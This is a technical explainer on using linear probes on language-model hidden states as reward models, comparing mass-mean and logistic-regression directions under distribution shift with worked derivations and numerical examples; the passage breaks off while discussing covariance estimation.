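# Mass-mean and logistic-regression probes as reward models under distribution shift

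## Using a linear probe as a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns one number, higher for a better response. Developers use these numbers to train language models on human feedback and to pick the best of several candidate responses. Most reward models are large language models fine-tuned on people's judgements of which response is better. A linear probe is a substitute that takes much less compute to train. It leaves the language model unchanged and scores a response with a weighted sum of the numbers the model computes internally while processing it.

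The formula needs a list of weights, which can be pictured as a direction and computed from labelled examples in more than one way. The mass-mean method subtracts the average internal state for bad responses from the average for good ones. Logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier, searches for the weights that best predict the labels. The two methods can produce quite different directions from the same examples, and the choice between them may matter most when the probe scores responses unlike those examples.

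### From hidden states to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the small model used in Kirin (2026), *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, this vector has 2,048 numbers. In the usual left-to-right models, a hidden state depends only on the token at its own position and the tokens before it. Only the last token's hidden state can therefore reflect the entire prompt and response, so researchers typically use it to summarize a whole response.

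A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a matching weight, adds up the products (this sum is the inner product, w·h), and may add a constant b:

score(h) = w·h + b

The weights w form a vector with as many entries as h, and the score measures how far a hidden state lies along that vector's direction. The constant adds the same amount to every score, so any difference in score between good and bad hidden states depends only on w.

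An ordinary reward model also ends in a linear layer. In the most common design, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this small layer sits on top of a language model and turns the final hidden state at the last token into a single score. Developers of an ordinary reward model usually fine-tune the underlying network as well, whereas with a probe they keep the network frozen and fit only w (and perhaps b).

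*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWIFT, a reward model closely related to a linear probe. SWIFT reads the hidden states of all layers and uses two linear maps, one to give each token a reward and one to set how much that token counts in the average. On Llama-3.1-8B it has about 270,000 parameters, while the reward models it was compared with have 7 to 13 billion. Three language models wrote up to 64 solutions to each problem, and each reward model chose one. On MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, SWIFT's choices were correct 57.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.9% for the best full-size reward model. But SWIFT was trained on 6,000 problems from the same collection, and only one of the other reward models got comparable tuning. The result shows that hidden states carry enough information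 to rank solutions, at least when the test problems resemble the training problems.

Human preference looks harder to recover than mathematical correctness. Kirin fitted a linear probe on 32,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations in which a person chose between two final replies. The probe picked the person's choice in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs. Always picking the longer reply would have been right in 51.8%, so the signal is real but weak, at least in this one small model.

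### One response pair, step by step

A response pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one of them labelled better. Take the prompt "What is 17 times 6?" with the responses "102" and "112". A linear probe handles it like this:

1. Run the language model on the prompt followed by response 1, and keep the hidden state h₁ at a chosen layer and token position.
2. Do the same for the prompt followed by response 2, which gives h₂.
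3. Subtract: h₁ − h₂.
4. Take the inner product of that difference with w.
5. If the result is positive, response 1 wins. If it is negative, response 2 wins.

With made-up hidden states of only three numbers, let h₁ = (2, 0, 7), h₂ = (1, 1, 7) and w = (1, −0.5, 3). The difference is (1, −1, 0), its inner product with w is 1.5, and "102" wins. The third number stands for something the two responses share, such as the prompt being about arithmetic. It drops out of the comparison even though w gives it the largest weight. (In real hidden states the shared part rarely cancels so exactly.)

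Scoring each response separately and comparing the scores gives the same result, because w·(h₁ − h₂) = w·h₁ − w·h₂. Here the separate scores are 23 and 21.5. The constant b would cancel in the subtraction. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the difference x into a probability, so 1.5 becomes about 82%. The fine-tuned reward models tested in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, a benchmark of how reward models generalise (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), also compare responses this way.

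The probe is fitted on the same differences. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) subtracted the last-token hidden state of the rejected response from that of the chosen response and labelled the difference 1. They also included the reverse difference, labelled 0, because otherwise every example would have the same label. They then ran logistic regression on both sets of differences at every layer. The alternative is to fit the probe on single responses labelled good or bad. Kirin tried both methods on the same data. The probe fitted on differences ranked 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly and the probe fitted on single responses 60.8%, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

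Pairs also make it easy to overstate accuracy by accident, as happened in earlier versions of Kirin's paper, which it later corrects. A nonlinear evaluator from the first version scored 94.9% when the better reply always came first but 19.2% when the replies were swapped, because it had mostly learned to favour whichever came first. Averaged over both orders, it scored 64.7%. A linear probe on differences with no constant term cannot have this order bias, because swapping the replies exactly flips the sign of its score. Its accuracy can still be inflated if training data leaks into the test set, as in the first version, which reported 84.5% for a linear probe on test rows derived from the probe's own training pairs. Keeping everything that comes from one pair on the same side of the train-test split removes this error.

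### Why the training data and the test data differ

Labels tend to be unavailable where a reward model would be most useful. A person can check a grocery list for a healthy meal, but it is harder to check whether a proposed research programme would make AI systems safer. If AI systems come to exceed human abilities, even experts may struggle to judge their outputs. One approach, described by Clymer and colleagues, is to train the reward model on a restricted set of examples whose labels developers trust, and rely on it to generalise to the rest. The data used to fit the probe are the source, and the shifted data it must then work on are the target.

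This makes testing difficult, because nobody has the labels needed to count mistakes on a real target. Experimenters therefore use stand-ins, which are targets whose labels they know but withhold from the probe. Clymer and colleagues compare these to wind tunnels for testing aircraft parts. Their rules forbid using any target data for tuning, and a method sees only one target example at a time during testing, so it cannot look for clusters in that data. How well success on a stand-in carries over to questions nobody can check can only be judged by analogy, hence the benchmark's name.

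Targets can differ from sources in several ways, and the experiments mostly concern three.

A difficulty shift changes how hard the items are. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues used true and false addition statements, such as "31 + 46 = 77", in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number being added, fitted probes on the easiest quarter of the statements, and tested them on the hardest quarter.

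In a topic shift the subject matter changes. One of the GENIES shifts goes from Python programming tasks to questions on US history.

A framing shift keeps the content of a text but changes its wording or attribution. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) had a language model rewrite 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles. They then tested whether a probe fitted on formal textbook prose could judge the same kind of claim written in the shorthand of a clinical note.

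### Accuracy on single items, accuracy on pairs, and AUROC

Whether a probe still works after a distribution shift depends partly on the metric. Single-item accuracy is the share of responses correctly classified as good or bad, where a response counts as good if its score is above a chosen threshold. Accuracy on pairs needs no threshold. It is the share of pairs of responses to the same prompt in which the better response gets the higher score, and guessing gets 50%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores above a randomly drawn negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. It also needs no threshold, but unlike accuracy on pairs, it compares responses across different prompts.

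A small example shows how pairwise accuracy, AUROC and accuracy at a fixed threshold differ. Suppose the good and bad responses to one prompt score 5 and 4, and those to a second prompt score 2 and 1. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, so pairwise accuracy is 1. AUROC compares every good response with every bad one, including across prompts. It is 0.75 because the good response that scores 2 ranks below the bad one that scores 4. A threshold of 1.5 also classifies three of the four responses correctly. If a distribution shift adds 10 to every score and the threshold stays at 1.5, pairwise accuracy and AUROC don't change, but accuracy at the threshold falls to 0.5 because all four responses are now classified as good.

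| Measure | Original scores (5, 4, 2, 1) | All scores raised by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-item accuracy, threshold 1.5 | 75% | 50% |
| Accuracy on pairs | 100% | 100% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If a shift raises every score by the same amount, enough to put every response above the old threshold, single-item accuracy falls to chance but the ranking does not change. As Mallen and colleagues note, AUROC does not change under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. Such a shift therefore lowers only single-item accuracy. A shift that raises scores by different amounts for different prompts can also lower AUROC, but pairwise accuracy does not change as long as both responses to a prompt shift by the same amount.

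The best threshold can move a long way in real probes. Mishra and colleagues computed it separately for each writing style, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for one of their four language models it ranged from 0.04 to 1.00. Ranking was affected far less. Averaged over the four models, logistic-regression probes fitted on textbook prose had an AUROC of 0.775 on held-out textbook items, which fell by 0.095 on the other three styles. Such a probe could have low single-item accuracy with a threshold fixed in advance and still keep most of its ranking ability. Accuracy on single items and on pairs can differ even without a shift. Kirin's probe fitted on single replies labelled 54.9% of them correctly but ranked 60.8% of pairs correctly, probably in part because subtracting one score from the other removes much of what the shared conversation contributes to each.

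In a separate test, Mishra and colleagues fitted probes on seven medical specialties and tried them on eight others, and AUROC fell by only 0.031. It fell by 0.21, about twice the drop from new writing styles, when they applied the textbook probe to MedMCQA, a different medical exam dataset. Rewriting 100 of the MedMCQA questions in the format of the original exam left AUROC almost unchanged (0.559, against 0.561 before rewriting). By elimination, the researchers suspect that the drop came from how the exam's wrong answers were written, though they did not test this directly. A fall in performance between two datasets is therefore weak evidence about the effect of topic or framing unless the experimenter holds the other differences fixed.

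A reward model that chooses between responses to one prompt only needs to rank those responses correctly. Given the same labelled hidden states from the source distribution, the mass-mean method and logistic regression each produce a single vector w. Both vectors are then used in the same way to score responses, and the sign of the difference between two scores determines which response ranks higher. One hypothesis is that the mass-mean vector ranks responses correctly more often on the target distribution, but published results on this are mixed.

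The choice of layer and token position also affects how well a probe works. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on middle layers tended to transfer better than probes on later ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that hidden states at a statement's last word sometimes varied mainly with the word itself, regardless of whether the statement was true. A fair comparison therefore fits the mass-mean and logistic-regression directions on hidden states from the same layer and token position.

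## How the two directions are defined and related

### The mass-mean direction

Let μ⁺ be the mean hidden state of the good responses and μ⁻ the mean hidden state of the bad ones. The mass-mean direction is

δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Computing the mass-mean direction δ requires no optimiser and no settings. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, with good responses at (0.25, 0) and (0.75, 3) and bad ones at (−0.25, 0) and (−0.75, −3). The means are (0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −1.5), so δ = (1, 3). The probe gives the second number three times the weight of the first, even though the first number alone separates the two classes.

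With a threshold halfway between the two means, this probe assigns each hidden state to the class whose mean is nearer. Statisticians call this the nearest-centroid classifier.

### Logistic regression as a weighted mean difference

Logistic regression treats the score as a statement about probability. Write y = +1 for a good response, y = −1 for a bad one, and σ for the logistic function. The probe then gives the correct label the probability σ(y(w·h + b)), and training looks for the w and b that minimise

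L(w, b) = average over examples of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + (γ/2)‖w‖²

The average is the logistic loss. An example whose score is far on the correct side adds almost nothing to the loss, while one whose score is far on the wrong side adds an amount roughly proportional to the size of the score. The last term is the L2 penalty, which grows with the length of w. A larger γ makes w shorter and also changes its direction.

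The gradient shows why. With respect to w it is

∇L = −(average of pᵢyᵢhᵢ) + γw, where pᵢ = σ(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))

Here pᵢ is the probability that the current probe gives to the wrong label. Each step of gradient descent moves w a small distance against the gradient, which adds the hidden states of good responses to w and subtracts those of bad ones, each in proportion to its pᵢ. In the example above, with w = (1, 3) and b = 0, the good response at (0.25, 0) scores 0.25 and has p = 0.44, while the good response at (0.75, 3) scores 9.75 and has p = 0.00006. The next step therefore gives the first response about 7,500 times the weight of the second.

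At the minimum the gradient is zero, so γw equals the average of pᵢyᵢhᵢ. If b is not penalised, the pᵢ of the good responses also have the same sum as the pᵢ of the bad ones. Together, these conditions make w point from a weighted mean of the bad hidden states to a weighted mean of the good ones, with the pᵢ as weights. Penalised logistic regression therefore also finds a difference of means, but it gives more weight to responses near the boundary or on the wrong side of it than to responses that are easy to classify.

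A very strong penalty evens out the weights. As γ grows, w shrinks toward zero, and for balanced classes every pᵢ approaches 1/2. At w = 0 and b = 0, the gradient is

−½ × (average of yᵢhᵢ) = −¼(μ⁺ − μ⁻) = −δ/4

For large γ, the solution is therefore close to δ/(4γ), a short vector in the mass-mean direction. If the classes differ in size, including an unpenalized constant b keeps w close to this direction. If b is omitted and the data are not centred, w also includes part of the overall mean. Gradient descent from zero also takes its first step along δ, so stopping very early has an effect similar to a strong penalty.

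Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, reached this limit by approximating the loss with a straight line near zero. The limit also holds for support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier, which they used to show how the direction changes with the penalty. They took pairs of handwritten digits, with 3,000 images of each digit, and trained classifiers at 81 penalty strengths for every pair. At the strongest penalties, the classifier's direction was parallel to the mean difference. As the penalty weakened, it tilted toward directions in which the images varied little. According to *Large dimensional analysis of general margin based classification methods* (2019), all margin-based classifiers of this type perform alike once the penalty is large enough, so the choice of loss function hardly matters there.

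### Without a penalty: the maximum-margin direction

With γ = 0, the result depends on whether the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some w and b give every good response a positive score and every bad one a negative score. If they are, the loss has no minimum, because doubling such a w and b doubles every score and so lowers the loss. The length of w can therefore grow without limit.

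Its direction still settles. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps of gradient descent on a probe without a constant,

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows far more slowly

where ŵ is the shortest vector that satisfies yᵢ(ŵ·hᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example. This is the maximum-margin separator, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The reason is visible in the pᵢ. Once all the scores are large, pᵢ is close to exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ)), so the examples with the smallest correct-side scores outweigh all the others by exponentially growing factors. In the end w is a combination of those nearest examples only. In the four-response example the limit is (1, 0), at 72° to the mass-mean direction (1, 3). The two responses far from the boundary help determine δ and have no influence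 on the limit.

The probe converges to the maximum-margin direction very slowly. For almost every dataset, the distance to that direction shrinks like 1/log t, so going from a thousand training steps to a million only about halves it. A probe may therefore still be far from the maximum-margin direction when its training loss is tiny. Soudry and colleagues also note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam change the direction the probe converges to.

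Many fitting programs use a small penalty rather than none. Soudry and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Rosset and colleagues that the solution approaches the same maximum-margin direction as the penalty goes to zero. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) shows that gradient descent converges to a direction if and only if the penalised solutions converge to that direction as the penalty vanishes. With a fixed penalty above zero, the solution is generally not the maximum-margin one.

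Training data for probes are usually separable because hidden states have so many dimensions. Suppose there are n training examples whose d-dimensional hidden states are linearly independent, which requires n to be no larger than d. The conditions w·hᵢ = yᵢ are then n equations in at least n unknowns, and they have a solution w that separates the data whatever the labels are. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses this argument for d much larger than n. A few hundred responses with thousands of dimensions each would be separable even if they were labeled good or bad at random.

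The boundary between separable and non-separable data lies beyond n = d. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) build on Thomas Cover's result that, in high dimensions, data with coin-flip labels are almost surely separable when n is below 2d and almost surely not separable when n is above 2d. For hidden states of 2,048 numbers, the boundary is at about 4,096 examples. Candès and Sur proved that the boundary rises as the features predict the label better. Unequal classes also raise it. If 90% of labels are positive and the features don't predict them, the data stay separable up to nearly four examples per dimension. Their proof assumes Gaussian features, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the threshold to elliptical distributions.

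By this measure, Kirin's 32,000 preference pairs, with 2,048 numbers each and a weak signal, should be far too many to separate. In that case, logistic regression has a finite minimum, and the maximum-margin limit doesn't apply.

### The corrected direction and ideal logistic regression

When the data are not separable, the direction of logistic regression depends on how hidden states vary within each class. The within-class covariance Σ records this variation. To compute it, subtract from each hidden state the mean of its own class and average the products of every two coordinates:

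Σ = average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ, with μ the mean of h's own class

The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each number, and the other entries show how two numbers vary together. The corrected mass-mean direction is

Σ⁻¹δ

This is the direction used in linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. It has the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance of any direction.

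Marks and Tegmark interpret the corrected probe geometrically. Multiplying every hidden state by Σ^(−1/2) "whitens" the data, so that variation within the classes has the same size in every direction. The dot product of the whitened mean difference and a whitened hidden state is (Σ^(−1/2)δ)·(Σ^(−1/2)h) = δᵀΣ⁻¹h, which is the corrected probe's score.

Suppose two large classes have the same mean difference as before, δ = (1, 3), and the two numbers vary independently within each class, with variances 1 and 9. The class means then differ by one standard deviation in each number. The corrected direction is (1/1, 3/9) = (1, ⅓), which gives the second number a third of the weight of the first. The mass-mean direction gives the second number three times the weight of the first.

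Marks and Tegmark's Theorem F.1 concerns classes that follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. For such classes, logistic regression with unlimited data and no penalty has the corrected direction. The proof is short if it starts from Bayes' rule, as in the derivation by Mai and Liao (2019), in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*:

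1. Let good and bad responses be equally common, with means μ and −μ and shared covariance Σ. Then δ = 2μ.
2. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a response with hidden state h is good are ½(h + μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h + μ) − ½(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ).
3. The terms in hᵀΣ⁻¹h and μᵀΣ⁻¹μ cancel, which leaves 2μᵀΣ⁻¹h = δᵀΣ⁻¹h.
4. The true probability that the response is good is therefore σ(δᵀΣ⁻¹h). A logistic probe with w = Σ⁻¹δ and b = 0 gives exactly this probability.
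5. The expected logistic loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. As long as Σ has an inverse, no other w produces them, so the minimum is at w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Unequal class frequencies, or means that are not centred on zero, change only b. If the two classes have different covariances, the proof fails because the terms in hᵀΣ⁻¹h no longer cancel.

The theorem in Marks and Tegmark's appendix omits a minus sign in the loss and restricts w to length 1. The restriction is a substantive mistake because limiting the length of w acts like a penalty and generally moves the best direction away from Σ⁻¹δ. The theorem holds when the loss is minimized without this restriction.

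### One family, from LDA to mass-mean

The corrected direction requires an inverse of Σ, which does not exist when Σ comes from fewer examples than a hidden state has numbers. The usual repair adds a multiple of the identity matrix I:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

Along a direction in which the within-class variance is e (an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue e), this formula divides the matching component of δ by e + λ. When λ is far below every variance, the division is by e and the result is LDA. When λ is far above every variance, the formula divides all components by nearly the same number, and the direction becomes that of δ. For δ = (1, 3) and variances of 1 and 9:

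| λ | Weights, scaled so that the first is 1 | Angle to δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LDA) | (1, 0.33) | 53° |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 27° |
| 27 | (1, 2.33) | 5° |
| Infinite (mass-mean) | (1, 3) | 0° |

Other paths join the same two ends. *Weight Vector Tuning and Asymptotic Analysis of Binary Linear Classifiers* (2021) splits the LDA direction into a part along δ and a part at right angles to it, then scales the second part by a number between 0 and 1. The path through Σ + λI is more useful here because penalised classifiers follow it. Fitting the labels +1 and −1 by least squares with an L2 penalty gives a member of the family exactly, up to length. For logistic regression the match is approximate. Mai and Liao analysed two Gaussian classes with shared covariance when n and d are both large and of similar size. They found that the penalised solution scatters around a multiple of

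(γI + θΣ)⁻¹δ

where θ is a positive number that depends on the data, the loss and the penalty. This is the family member with λ = γ/θ. If the unpenalised solution exists, it scatters around Σ⁻¹δ.

"Logistic regression" can thus mean a direction close to LDA, one close to the maximum-margin separator, or one that is almost the mass-mean direction. A comparison with mass-mean is incomplete unless the experimenter reports both the penalty γ and the scale of the hidden states, because multiplying every hidden state by 10 has the same effect on the fitted direction as dividing γ by 100.

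The scale varies by orders of magnitude between language models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) computed the family for three models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* and measured τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. It was about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B-it. A λ of 1 is therefore about 100τ in LLaMA, well toward the mass-mean end, and less than a thousandth of τ in Gemma. This is why they report λ as a multiple of τ.

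Preprocessing can also move a probe along the path unintentionally. Researchers often standardise hidden states by dividing each component by its standard deviation. A mass-mean probe on standardised states is equivalent to a probe on the original states whose direction is δ with each component divided by the variance of the corresponding hidden-state component. This corrects for the diagonal of the covariance, using the total variance rather than the within-class variance, so the result is no longer the plain mass-mean direction.

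The direction approaches LDA as λ goes to zero only if Σ has an inverse. Sadeghi and Becker show that it otherwise approaches the part of δ that lies outside all the within-class variation in the training data. Along that direction, all good training responses get the same score and all bad ones get another, but the scores of new responses may vary.

### When the directions coincide, and how far apart they can be

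The mass-mean and corrected directions coincide exactly when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that Σδ is a multiple of δ. Then Σ⁻¹δ and every other member of the family are also multiples of δ. In the simplest case, Σ is proportional to the identity, so the variance is equal in every direction. The directions also coincide when the variation within the classes is very uneven, provided that δ lies along one of its principal axes.

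Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, note that the directions also stay strongly aligned if Σ + λI has a bounded condition number. The condition number κ is the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest, M/m. A standard inequality turns this into an explicit bound on the angle:

cos(angle between δ and Σ⁻¹δ) ≥ 2√κ / (κ + 1)

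To prove it, write u = Σ⁻¹δ, so that Σu = δ. Every eigenvalue e of Σ lies between m and M, so (M − e)(e − m) ≥ 0, which rearranges to (M + m)e ≥ e² + mM. Applying this to u gives (M + m)(u·δ) ≥ ‖δ‖² + mM‖u‖². The right-hand side is at least 2√(mM)‖δ‖‖u‖, because a² + b² ≥ 2ab. Dividing both sides by (M + m)‖δ‖‖u‖ gives the bound.

The angle is at most 19° when the condition number κ is 2, 53° when it is 9, and 79° when it is 100. The example with variances of 1 and 9 reaches the 53° limit. For the rest of the family, the same bound holds with κ replaced by (M + λ)/(m + λ), which falls toward 1 as λ grows.

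In real hidden states, the angle can come close to the wide end of this range. Sadeghi and Becker measured it in three language models, using answers labelled true or false and reviews labelled positive or negative. At the small-λ end of their family, the probe direction had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so the two ends of the family were roughly 63° to 76° apart. By the bound, a cosine of 0.25 requires Σ + λI to have a condition number of at least 62.

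### What changes with response pairs

If each prompt has one good response with hidden state h⁺ and one bad response with hidden state h⁻, the difference for each pair is D = h⁺ − h⁻. The mean of D over all pairs is the mean of h⁺ minus the mean of h⁻, which is μ⁺ − μ⁻ = δ. Pairing the responses therefore doesn't change the mass-mean direction, and pairing each good response with a bad one from another prompt would give the same δ.

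Logistic regression does change, because on pairs it becomes a Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed this model in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has a strength s, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability σ(s₁ − s₂). For a linear probe the strength is the score, so the good response wins with probability σ(w·D), and the loss is

L(w) = average over pairs of log(1 + exp(−w·D)) + (γ/2)‖w‖²

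This is ordinary logistic regression on the differences, with every label equal to +1 and no constant. Adding the reversed differences with the opposite label, as Sinha and colleagues did, repeats each term of the loss without changing the solution. At w = 0 the gradient is −δ/2, so a strong penalty again gives the mass-mean direction, but here the classes don't need to be balanced.

Taking differences also changes the covariance. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a part that both responses share, such as the topic of the prompt, and a part specific to that response. Let the shared part have covariance S and each specific part have covariance U, with all the parts independent. The covariance within each class is then Σ = S + U. The shared part cancels in the differences, so their covariance is 2U.

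The proof for Gaussian classes also applies here, with D and −D in place of good and bad hidden states. The ideal pairwise probe has w = 2(2U)⁻¹δ = U⁻¹δ, whereas the ideal probe on single responses has w = (S + U)⁻¹δ. If the responses share nothing, S is zero and the two probes are the same. If they share a lot, the single-response probe gives little weight to directions in which prompts vary, but this variation does not reduce the pairwise probe's weight on those directions.

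This can bring logistic regression closer to mass-mean or push it further away. In the earlier example, δ = (1, 3) and the variances are 1 and 9. If 8 of the 9 units come from the prompt, the separate parts have a variance of 1 in both numbers, and the ideal pairwise direction is (1, 3), the same as mass-mean. If instead the within-class variances are equal and the prompt contributes to only one of them, the single-response direction matches mass-mean but the pairwise direction does not. For pairs, the condition number of the covariance of the differences bounds the angle between the logistic-regression and mass-mean directions.

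Pairing also makes the data more likely to be separable. A thousand responses become 500 differences, and the probe only needs to give each difference a positive score. Since Candès and Sur's threshold is the same with or without a constant, randomly ordered pairs of 2,048-number hidden states should stay separable up to about 4,096 pairs, or 8,192 responses. Below that number, unpenalised logistic regression converges towards the direction that maximises the smallest score gap between a good response and its bad partner, for a given length of w. The pairs with the smallest gaps determine that direction, whereas the mean difference weights every pair equally.

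## What covariance correction gains and what it costs

Logistic regression and the corrected direction both adjust the mean difference for how hidden states vary within each class. On data like the source, this adjustment tends to separate good responses from bad ones better. It also makes the probe depend on a pattern of variation that the target data may not share.

### How an unrelated feature tilts the probe

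Marks and Tegmark present this adjustment as a weakness of logistic regression, using hypothetical data. Suppose a language model represents truth along a direction t, and an unrelated feature, such as the length of a statement, along a direction f that is not at right angles to t. Each hidden state is then

h = y·t + z·f + noise

where y is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and z is the amount of the unrelated feature. The value of z varies from statement to statement, but its average is the same for true and false statements.

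The mean hidden state of the true statements is t plus some multiple of f, and that of the false statements is −t plus the same multiple of f. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives δ = 2t, so the mass-mean direction is exactly the truth direction.

A probe along t is still subject to interference, because its score includes z(t·f). If t·f is positive, statements with a lot of the unrelated feature score higher whether or not they are true. Logistic regression lowers its loss by tilting w away from t so that w·f is closer to zero. Marks and Tegmark assume separable data, for which the tilt ends at the maximum-margin separator. For overlapping Gaussian classes and no penalty, it ends at the corrected direction Σ⁻¹δ.

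This overlap may be typical. Marks and Tegmark cite the hypothesis of Elhage and colleagues (2022) that neural networks represent more features than they have dimensions, known as superposition. If so, the feature directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

But the direction that best detects truth can differ from the direction that represents it. Sadeghi and Becker make this point using a result that Haufe and colleagues published in 2014 for brain imaging. Multiplying the corrected direction by the covariance of all the hidden states gives a multiple of δ. The corrected probe is therefore a filter for a signal that lies along δ, and its tilt away from δ is not evidence that it detects something other than truth. The tilt helps on more data from the source, and becomes a weakness only if the unrelated feature behaves differently on the target.

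### The correction as whitening, in two dimensions

A small example shows the size of the gain. Let truth lie along t = (1, 0), with equal numbers of good responses (y = +1) and bad ones (y = −1). The nuisance feature lies along f = (0.6, 0.8), and its value z has mean 0 and variance 4 in both classes. Noise adds a variance of 0.25 along each axis, and both the nuisance and the noise are Gaussian. The within-class covariance Σ = 4ffᵀ + 0.25I has rows (1.69, 1.92) and (1.92, 2.81).

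The corrected probe is the mass-mean probe of the whitened data. In two dimensions, the whole calculation is short:

1. Find the directions of greatest and least variation. The greatest is along f, with a variance of 4.25. The least is along g = (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to f, with a variance of 0.25.
2. Divide each hidden state's component along f by 2.06 and its component along g by 0.5, the two standard deviations. Both components now have a variance of 1.
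3. Take the direction between the class means. Since t = 0.6f + 0.8g, the mean of the good responses is now at 0.29 along f and 1.6 along g, and the mean of the bad ones is directly opposite.
4. Divide by the standard deviations once more, to get a direction that works on the original hidden states. This gives 0.14 along f and 3.2 along g, or (2.64, −1.81) on the original axes.

The corrected direction is Σ⁻¹t. Scaled so that its first weight is 1, it is (1, −0.68), which is 34° from t. Its inner product with f is 0.05, compared with 0.6 for the mass-mean direction, so the correction removes about nine-tenths of the interference.

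A probe w with a threshold of zero classifies a share Φ(w·t / √(wᵀΣw)) of the responses correctly, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For the mass-mean probe, w·t is 1 and the standard deviation √(wᵀΣw) is √1.69 = 1.3, so its accuracy is Φ(0.77), or 78%. The corrected probe also has w·t = 1, but its standard deviation is 0.61, so its accuracy is Φ(1.63), or 95%.

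The second number in the hidden state contains no information about truth, but it measures the nuisance, so the corrected probe gives it a weight of −0.68. Subtracting part of it removes most of what the nuisance added to the first number. On a target where the second number measures something else, the same subtraction adds error.

### When the target changes

Marks and Tegmark fitted each probe on a random 80% of a dataset. They used the covariance-corrected direction to test it on the remaining 20%, and the plain mean difference to test it on any other dataset. They reasoned that Σ describes the interference only in data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Their experiments don't test this choice, because every mass-mean transfer score comes from the uncorrected probe.

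The two-dimensional example shows when the rule is right. The table gives accuracies for probes fitted on the source, where every new nuisance has a variance of 4. The middle column is for the probe with direction (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where λ = 2.25 is the average variance of the two numbers. Its direction, (1, −0.38), lies between those of the other two probes.

| Target | Mass-mean | Halfway | Corrected |
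|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the source | 78% | 89% | 95% |
| Nuisance has four times the variance | 66% | 78% | 94% |
| Nuisance vanishes | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| New nuisance along (0, 1) replaces the old one | 98% | 86% | 75% |
| New nuisance along (0, 1) joins the old one | 78% | 82% | 75% |
| New nuisance along (0.6, −0.8) replaces the old one | 78% | 70% | 66% |

If the nuisance vanishes, the corrected probe is slightly less accurate than mass-mean. Mass-mean rises to Φ(2), about 98%, while the corrected probe stays at 95% because it still carries the extra noise of the second number. The corrected probe becomes much less accurate if a nuisance of variance 4 along (0, 1) replaces the old one. The new nuisance doesn't affect the mass-mean score, since (0, 1) is at right angles to t, but the corrected probe multiplies it by −0.68, which lowers that probe's accuracy to 75%.

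The correction therefore helps when the target keeps the source's covariance, though an exact match isn't necessary. If the same nuisance becomes stronger, the correction helps even more, as the second row shows. If it becomes weaker, the corrected probe still beats the uncorrected one until the nuisance's variance falls below about 0.33, a twelfth of its original value. The correction can't handle variation in a new direction that nothing in the source data indicated should be avoided.

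Mass-mean isn't generally protected against new nuisances either. The one along (0, 1) had no effect on it only because that direction is orthogonal to t. A new nuisance along (0.6, −0.8) overlaps with t and lowers mass-mean's accuracy from 98% to 78%. It lowers the corrected probe's accuracy even more, but a nuisance of variance 4 along t would leave both at about 68–69%. The example also assumes that the nuisance is independent of the label, since a confound would tilt the mean difference.

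For response pairs, the value of the correction depends on whether the nuisance differs between the two responses. If it varies independently in each, as length might, the corrected probe ranks 99% of source pairs correctly and mass-mean ranks 86%. If the nuisance is instead the topic of the prompt, both responses share it, so comparing them cancels its effect without any correction. Mass-mean then ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly, and a corrected probe fitted on single responses ranks 99.0%.

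### Estimating the covariance

The example assumes Σ is known exactly. In practice, an experimenter must estimate it from the labelled examples, which is much harder than estimating two means. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the mean difference has 4,096 entries, while the covariance has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

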